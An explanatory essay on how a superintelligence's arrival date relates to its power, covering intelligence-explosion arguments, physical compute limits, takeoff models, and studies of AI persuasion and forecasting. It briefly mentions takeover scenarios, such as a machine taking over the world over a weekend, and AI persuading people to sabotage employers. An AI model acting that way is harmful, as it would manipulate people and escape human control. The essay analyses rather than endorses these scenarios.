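# Distant superintelligence: how arrival date relates to power and expected impact

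## Superintelligence, power and arrival dates: the terms of the comparison

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, and forecasts of when the first will arrive range from a few years from now to a century or more. The arrival date determines how long people have to prepare. It is a separate question whether the date also affects how powerful the system will be when it arrives.

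Suppose a laboratory builds the first superintelligence in 2030 in one scenario and in 2080 in another. The dates alone don't tell us which system is more powerful, or whether the later one changes the world less. The extra fifty years might give governments time to build defences, but they might also give industry time to build many more chips. Weighing these points requires agreeing on what "powerful" means and at what point to compare the two systems.

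### Capability, power and impact

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Power is how much a system can change the world, which depends on its capability, the resources it controls and the opposition it meets. A program that can design a working vaccine in an afternoon has almost no power if it runs on a sealed computer and nobody reads its output. A million copies with laboratories and money would have enormous power, even though no single copy is more capable. Two equally capable systems could therefore differ widely in power if one arrives in 2030 and the other in 2080, because the chips, robots, rivals and laws around them will differ.

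Expected impact is the size of the change a system would cause, multiplied by the probability of that change and by the weight given to its date. One way to set this weight is with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit or harm counts for less with each year of delay. At one per cent a year, a benefit in 2080 counts for about 60 per cent of the same benefit in 2030. Someone can therefore think a system arriving in 2080 would be as powerful as one arriving in 2030 and still assign it a smaller expected impact, either because they discount later effects or because they doubt that it will ever exist.

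A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. One common milestone is human-level AI, which can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Takeoff is the period of rising capability around and beyond that level, and a takeoff speed means little unless its starting and ending milestones are stated. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, forecasts progress from an "Automated Coder", which can replace an AI project's entire coding staff, to a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which makes all the human researchers obsolete, and then to superintelligence. The forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive is a timeline, and the period from then until superintelligence is takeoff. Even one person's timeline can span decades. One of the group's forecasters gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027 and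 a 90 per cent chance by 2085.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Using ten times as many chips, with algorithms that need a tenth of the computation for the same result, increases effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that if past trends hold, twelve orders of magnitude would equal about four jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each jump therefore takes about three orders of magnitude. Forethought also put the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months, or a factor of about 16 per year.

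Capability has no such natural unit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, so a higher score suggests that a model is better but not how many times better. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows the problem in the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an AI succeeds half the time. Fithian re-estimated it on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The question of whether the later system would be more capable has an answer, at least in principle,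 but the question of whether it would be twice as capable mostly does not, unless someone names the scale.

### Three ways to compare an early and a late superintelligence

One can compare the 2030 system and the 2080 system at the moment each crosses the same capability threshold. Their capability is then roughly equal by construction, but their power can differ. The equality is only rough because a developer who advances in large steps may overshoot the threshold. The choice of threshold also matters a good deal. The AI Futures Project counts a system as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional. In *The Singularity* (2010), an analysis of the idea that AI will improve itself far beyond us, the philosopher David Chalmers sets a much higher threshold. He requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the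 most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also fixes the human baseline at present-day standards. Without some such rule, the threshold could rise by 2080 if people have brain implants by then, and the later system would have to be more capable to qualify.

A comparison at the same age puts the 2030 system in 2035 beside the 2080 system in 2085. The two may differ in capability, depending on how fast each system, or its successors, improved over those five years. Most disagreement about takeoff bears on this comparison. If late takeoffs are slower than early ones, the later system is weaker at five years old even though both started with equal capability.

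The third comparison looks at both worlds on the same calendar date. In 2050, the early world has had superintelligence for twenty years and the late world has none. In 2080, the early world's superintelligence is fifty years old and the late world's is new. The earlier superintelligence is almost automatically ahead, unless its progress has already reached physical limits and the later one can catch up. But its fifty-year head start does not make the later superintelligence inherently weaker.

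People who mix these up can talk past one another. The 2080 system might be stronger on its first day than the 2030 system was on its own first day, but weaker than the 2030 system has become by 2080. Two people could then disagree about which system is more powerful and both be right.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

In this comparison, a near-term superintelligence is one that developers reach within a few years, starting from the systems they have now. Those systems are strong but very uneven. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave these two and four other models some of its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for an employee. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz,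 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates vary widely by type of task, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's specialists credit humans with most of the key ideas behind the latest models. The company also warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give the agents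 as the models improved, so the rise may not reflect capability alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores of the company's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted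 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

AI systems seem to be weakest at judgement. METR followed with a wider update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research and that the gap is widening. Even if Naam is only partly right, these systems are far from superintelligence as defined above. But they already do a real share of the work of improving AI, which the classic argument about superintelligence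 depends on.

### Good, Chalmers and the undated argument

The argument that machines would soon surpass human intelligence predates any system that could test it, and from the start it concerned what happens after such a machine arrives, rather than when. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who held in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but gives no date in the often-quoted passage that sets out the argument. There he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those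 activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid, accelerating progress in which AI improves AI.

Good also made a forecast, separate from his argument. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The forecast was wrong, but that doesn't refute the argument, which is that an intelligence explosion follows if such a machine is built, whatever the year.

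Chalmers made the separation explicit by giving the date and the pace their own slots. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a lower bar than the professional standard for human-level AI used above. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence at the mouse-to-human distance. His argument has three premises, each of which holds only if no "defeater", such as a disaster or a ban, gets in the way:

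1. Somebody will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after that.

Chalmers concludes, with the same proviso, that AI++ will arrive "before too long". He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". He calls these spans conservative and adds that "within years" would not be an unreasonable reading of "soon after". In 2010, he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he guessed that the chance of it arriving before 2100 was somewhere over one half.

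Readers have interpreted these spans differently. The philosopher Prinz (2013) infers from them that AI++ will not come within our lifetimes, but "within centuries" sets only an outer limit, which arrival in 2030 or 2080 would also meet. In *When Is “Soon”?*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasts the spans with Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine in a basement that grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. A weekend also falls "within decades", so Chalmers's wording leaves the speed of takeoff almost entirely open.

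The second premise is supported by the claim that most ways of making AI are "extendible", meaning that developers can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. For example, a better learning algorithm gives a better learner. Chalmers allows that brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, is not obviously extendible, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not necessarily more intelligent.

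The third premise rests on Good's argument as a chain of generations. Write G for some ability that includes skill at building systems with that same ability, and suppose that each generation exceeds its maker by at least a fixed ratio δ:

G(next system) ≥ δ × G(its maker)

If each generation is 1.1 times as intelligent as the last (δ = 1.1), a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. The argument depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this thesis. If a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, even an infinite series of gains produces a system only about 21 per cent better than the first.

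Speed is a separate factor. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. As Chalmers says, physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but he thinks the process could still carry speed far beyond the human range.

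These formulas contain no calendar date, but a date could influence several of their quantities: the ratio δ, the number of generations before returns run out, the time each generation takes, and the hardware on which the first one runs. A distant arrival date could make a superintelligence more or less powerful only through these quantities or through the world outside the system.

### The possible answers

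One possible answer is that power does not depend on the arrival date, because self-improvement brings every superintelligence to much the same level soon after it starts.

Another view is that the later superintelligence arrives, the less powerful it will be. A late date may be a sign that AI is hard to improve, and it may stay hard to improve beyond human level. The rest of the world also gets longer to prepare. The opposite view is that a later superintelligence will be more powerful, because each decade adds more chips, robots and data centres that a new system can use at once.

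The power of a late superintelligence could depend on why it is late. Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean whatever stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war that delays superintelligence to 2080 might leave few working chip factories, while a ban on AI research might leave the factories running for fifty years. If there is no defeater and the delay is only because nobody finds the right algorithm until 2080, the first system to run it could use hardware accumulated over half a century.

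## Upper limits on power and whether they depend on the date

The laws of physics will be the same in 2130 as in 2030. Any limit they set on how much computation a joule of energy can support, or on how much sunlight falls on the Earth, will be the same for a superintelligence built in either year. (Deep space is an exception, because the expansion of the universe slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach.) If a later superintelligence reaches a lower peak of power than an earlier one would have, the cause must be something other than physics.

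A superintelligence that arrives later can have less room to grow. Suppose chips can become a million times more efficient than they were in 2025, and human engineers make them a thousand times more efficient by 2080. A superintelligence that arrives then can gain only another thousandfold from better chips, while one that arrived in 2030 could have gained nearly the whole millionfold. The later intelligence explosion is smaller, but both systems end up with equally efficient chips.

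### How far away the limits are

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated how far the technology of early 2025 was from those limits. They call the work a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They leave out human constraints such as regulation, and accept that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do. Their estimate covers the energy efficiency of chips, the number of chips that industry can build and power, and software. Gains in these three areas multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

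The calculation for chips starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. The limit depends on the temperature but not on the date. A colder computer could erase more bits per joule, but on Earth the energy used for cooling would cancel the gain.

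The next step converts erasures into useful arithmetic. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8. Intermediate steps add a few more, and Davidson and colleagues round the total to 10:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit allows 3 million times as many, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude more. According to an Epoch AI estimate that the note uses, only about two of those orders of magnitude, a factor of 200, seem achievable with the present way of making chips. But the ceiling could also be higher than 6.5 orders of magnitude, because Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle get past it.

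In the note, energy is the limit on chip production. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Using collectors in space to capture all the energy the Sun emits would multiply this by a further billion.

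These are physical limits, and people might stop far short of them. Raising energy capture 3,000-fold would take roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, leaving much less for farms and forests.

Software has no equivalent of Landauer's limit, so Davidson and colleagues compare AI training with human learning. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training a future model, which they call GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ operations. (They made this guess well before OpenAI gave the name to a real model.) If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be 100,000 times more efficient, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

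The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution had to work within the physical constraints of a living body. Davidson put these further gains at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, in work that was still forthcoming when the note appeared. Adding the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

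The software figure is the weakest part of the estimate, and also the largest unless the estimate assumes capturing the Sun's whole output. The top of its range is 100 million times the bottom. The first five orders of magnitude depend on treating an AI's operation as equal in value to a brain's, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it might be worth more or less. These uncertainties make the midpoint of 13 less precise than it sounds. The same three researchers' March 2025 paper for Forethought gives about 12 in its web version, while the summary of the PDF version still gives about 13.

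How much of the work AI takes over determines which of these gains an intelligence explosion could use. The table gives the total room for growth in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Its last column gives the total in "GPT-sized" jumps, using Forethought's conversion of about three orders of magnitude per jump.

| What AI improves | February note | March paper (web version) | "GPT-sized" jumps |
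|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 13 | 12 | about 4 |
| Software and chip technology | 19 | 18 | about 6 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 24 | 23 | about 8 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 33 | 32 | about 11 |

The totals use 6 for chip technology and 5 for production on Earth, so rounding alone lowers the last two rows by an order of magnitude. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about software.

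The conversion into jumps is less reliable than the totals. It assumes that every thousandfold increase in effective compute will add as much capability as it did in the recent past. The evidence for this is a few models, and the table extrapolates from them across up to 33 orders of magnitude in which nobody has built anything. Capability also has no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was as large as the one before it, let alone whether the eleventh such step would be.

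More computing power does not necessarily make each system cleverer, either. Developers can use it to run more copies of the same system, which Forethought compares to hiring more researchers. Twenty-four orders of magnitude more computing power might therefore produce an immense workforce whose individual members are only somewhat better than the best people. It would still be extremely powerful, but not eight GPT-sized jumps more capable. The estimates support the claim that present systems could be improved a great deal, but they don't establish how much more capable systems would become.

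### A fifty-year head start

Suppose one superintelligence is built in 2030 and, in a separate scenario, another is built in 2080, and both start 24 orders of magnitude below the same limit. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a round figure near the recent rate, the first system reaches the limit in 2054, 26 years before the second is built. The second reaches it in 2104, and from then on the two are equal.

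Even if growth averages only threefold a year, the early system reaches the limit by 2080, because fifty triplings come to about 24 orders of magnitude. If growth averages only 1.5-fold a year, the early system is about nine orders of magnitude ahead in 2080. It reaches the limit around 2166, and the late system does so around 2216. Slower growth gives the early system a smaller lead on any given date, but the lead lasts longer.

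So the system that arrives earlier is more powerful when the two are compared on the same calendar date, even though neither has a higher ceiling. At equal ages they are always equally powerful, because the example gives them the same starting point and growth rate. Both assumptions are doubtful. A system that arrives in 2080 may start with fifty more years of chips and software, and each kind of improvement has its own time lags, so growth may not be smooth or equally fast in both worlds.

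If the two systems existed in the same world, the late one might never catch up. The limit on energy applies to the Earth or the Sun as a whole, and the late system could use only the energy the older one had left unused.

### The objection that power levels off first

These figures all concern computing power, and a system with a trillion times more of it may not be even twice as powerful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that AI will become more powerful than the people who use it.

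Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans owe their power to technology. Our biology has barely changed since prehistory, but unlike our ancestors, we can alter the planet's climate. AI is another such technology in their view, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent. They grant that machines beat us wherever speed is decisive, as in chess. But they think such cases are rare, and that in most of them people can leave the fast part to a narrow tool and control the rest themselves, as they do in nuclear reactors.

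They add that in many areas people already perform close to the best that anyone could, because what remains is "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves. A small calculation shows how this would work in forecasting. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

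p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

For an event with a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster who says 70 per cent has an average squared error of 0.21, and a decent one who says 60 per cent has an average of 0.22. No amount of intelligence can bring the average below 0.21, so the perfect forecaster's advantage is only 0.01.

The formula takes the true probability for granted, which is the weak point of the argument. A candidate may seem to have a 70 per cent chance of winning to someone who has read the polls, and a 95 per cent chance to someone who has also read every local newspaper and analysed every similar past election. Some of what looks like chance to a human forecaster may be missing information, and no one knows how much.

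Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

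If power did level off near the human level, a superintelligence from 2030 and one from 2080 would both reach the plateau soon after arriving. Most of the orders of magnitude in the table would add little to the power of either, and even a fifty-year head start would give little advantage. The arrival date would then hardly matter, for a reason unrelated to the Landauer limit.

Critics reject the premise. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other theses, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". That wording is the critics', but Narayanan and Kapoor make the milder claim that the concept is incoherent as people usually define it. A second reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. By late 2026 there was enough evidence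 to check both predictions.

### Persuasion

The most thorough test of persuasion is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It covers four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

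The human persuaders had a strong reason to try, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
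|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their improvement from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

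The AI lost its whole advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restricted AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

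Both sides can use this result. It fits the idea that good human debaters are near a ceiling on how much a short message can persuade, at least compared with the models of 2025 and 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed speed as irrelevant in most areas, and here speed accounted for a large advantage in an ordinary activity. Better tools might help people reduce that advantage. The experiment disabled copying and pasting and prevented the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so a canvasser with a library of prepared answers might do better.

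Participants in the policy conversations lost nothing by changing a survey answer, so none had to act against their own interest. The fourth experiment came a little closer to requiring this, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

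However, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of test. Discussing an earlier study in which an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. A gift of pennies is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings or sabotage their employer.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A system that talks to the same people every day might sustain or even increase the effect, but no participant in these experiments had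 more than brief contact with the AI.

AI already outperforms experts at persuading strangers by text, so the general idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion looks wrong. The narrower prediction about self-interest has not been refuted, mainly because no one has seriously tested it.

### Forecasting

Humans kept their lead longer in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four quarterly contests between AI systems and professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The AIs' score relative to the professionals went from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, so they were, if anything, falling further behind. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put its professionals ahead but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

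The gap then closed quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. ForecastBench is the institute's continuously updated test. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

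For the human side of that comparison, the institute used statistics to extrapolate from superforecasters' predictions it had last collected in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that those people worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise do consistently better. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but its point is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since they singled out teams with tools. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

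Another worry is that the AI systems may have copied market prices. On some questions they could see the current price, which already combines many people's judgements. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had received. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten the prices. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This is roughly what one would expect if prices were already near the limit of what anyone can know, or if there were too few questions to reveal a small advantage.

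AI has since done better in live competition. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that AIs also came second and fifth. The firm whose AI came fifth had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from market prices. A few months of profit could be luck, but this kind of betting does directly test whether an AI can beat the market.

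A forecaster who works with one of the AI firms compares such cups to exhibition matches in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), and doesn't think they prove that AI equals the best humans. He thinks AI has room to improve, partly because some of its failures are trivial, such as web pages that it cannot open. In his account, its main advantage is again speed. It can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can use detailed analysis where a person must rely on judgement.

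Parity between AI and human forecasters in 2026 doesn't settle this dispute, because it fits both theories. AI should catch up either way, then stop improving if human forecasters are near a ceiling, or keep improving if there is no ceiling nearby. A fair test would compare the best AI systems with teams of superforecasters using their own software, on the same questions at the same time, for long enough to see whether the AI's scores flatten.

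Even that would cover only the kind of question used in forecasting tournaments. A government usually wants to know what will happen if it adopts a policy, and AI's skill at such conditional forecasts is unproven. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But it reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

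### Tasks with a distant ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion as their examples, and both favour their argument, since elections involve chance and people can refuse to be persuaded. But in engineering tasks like chip design, human performance is nowhere near the best that physics allows. Landauer's limit would permit chips 3 million times more energy-efficient than those of early 2025. If technology is what makes humans powerful, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, then a system that could close much of that gap would add greatly to somebody's power, even if it predicted elections badly.

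They could reply that the power would belong to the people who used the system, and that new technology takes decades to spread through an economy. Both replies may be right, but neither implies that power stops rising near the human level, because they concern who controls the machines and how fast society adopts them.

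## Why a later arrival may mean a slower rise in power

Two superintelligences subject to the same physical limits may approach them at very different speeds. One reason to expect a superintelligence that arrives later to gain power more slowly is that the same cause could explain both. If each step in intelligence is hard to achieve, researchers take longer to reach human-level AI, and progress beyond it is also slow, whether people or machines do the research.

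Suppose researchers need ten steps to reach human-level AI and four more to reach superintelligence, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. If each step requires one order of magnitude, human-level AI is ten years away and superintelligence follows four years later. If each step requires three orders of magnitude, human-level AI is thirty years away and superintelligence follows twelve years later. Five years after human-level AI, the first case has had superintelligence for a year, while the second is less than halfway to it.

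In this example, human-level AI arrives late because the steps toward it are hard, so the argument applies only to delays caused by difficulty. A thirty-year ban on AI research would postpone human-level AI without making any step harder, and takeoff after the ban could be as fast as it would have been without one. The argument also assumes that the steps above human level are about as hard as the steps below it, which nobody can check yet.

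### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, one of the three researchers who estimated the physical limits, quantified this relationship in a 2023 model of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model starts from a guess about how many operations developers would need to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. It then calculates when better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets will make that training run feasible. In the model, AI systems do a growing share of the research, which speeds it up.

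Davidson's takeoff runs from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. It therefore ends at human-level AI, where many other definitions of takeoff begin. His best guess was that the full version would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 per cent version, a gap of four orders of magnitude. His probabilities for the length of takeoff depended heavily on the training requirement:

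| Operations needed to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ (his median) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 10³¹ | 40% | 70% | 90% |

These were personal judgements, conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100, and Davidson said they were in flux and not robust. In 2023 he doubted that AI could readily do even 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, so he reasoned that the 20 per cent mark had to lie between the systems of that time and human-level AI. If human-level AI needs only 10³¹ operations, the 20 per cent mark can't be very far below that.

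A low requirement also makes it easier to cross the gap quickly. Developers can enlarge their training runs very fast by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, but only until they are using most of them. Most of Davidson's takeoffs of under a year relied on this kind of growth. If human-level AI needs 10³⁶ operations, developers will probably have used up much of this room for growth before takeoff begins, and chip technology may be nearing its limits by then.

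Davidson found the opposite relationship when he held the training requirement fixed. A narrower gap then means the 20 per cent version arrives later, so AI spends less time helping with the research and human-level AI is delayed. In his simulations, shortening takeoff by two years delayed human-level AI by three years. So late arrivals go with slow takeoffs if the main uncertainty is how hard human-level AI is to build, and with fast takeoffs if the main uncertainty is how long partly capable AI will exist beforehand. The table shows the first pattern because its rows differ in the training requirement.

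The model is also less informative about superintelligence than about the approach to human-level AI. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a year unless people chose to go slower, because huge numbers of AI workers could join the research. He made that guess while using the higher training requirement. So even in his harder case, AI approaches human level gradually and then improves very fast, contrary to what the common-cause argument would suggest.

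With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with the newer data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Growth in these inputs is another possible common cause, because faster growth brings human-level AI closer and also shortens the time developers need to cross the remaining gap.

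### The AI Futures Model and its correlation

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the arrival of the Automated Coder. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with the research, and the chance that each doubling of the horizon gets easier.

After that point, progress depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less because a project has limited computing power for experiments, but an AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment.

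Taste improves as effective compute grows, but new ideas also get harder to find. The model combines these two rates in a parameter called b. It applies once AI does all the research, and it imagines that only taste improves from then on, with no extra chips and no better coding. If T₁ is the time it takes for AI's acceleration of research to double, and T₂ is the time for the next doubling, then

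b = T₂ ÷ T₁

When b is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, ten doublings take a little over three years. If b is 1.2, they take about 26 years.

The group's earlier model, built for its rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, had a b of about 0.7. The newer model is less aggressive. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, b is about 1.2 in the median case. It is below 1 in 38 per cent of simulations and no higher than in the *AI 2027* model in 17 per cent.

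In simulations where a "superhuman coder" arrives in 2027, that last figure is 35 per cent. The superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, matches a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times faster and have 30 copies each. So an early arrival roughly doubles the chance of a very explosive takeoff, although about two thirds of the early runs still don't have one.

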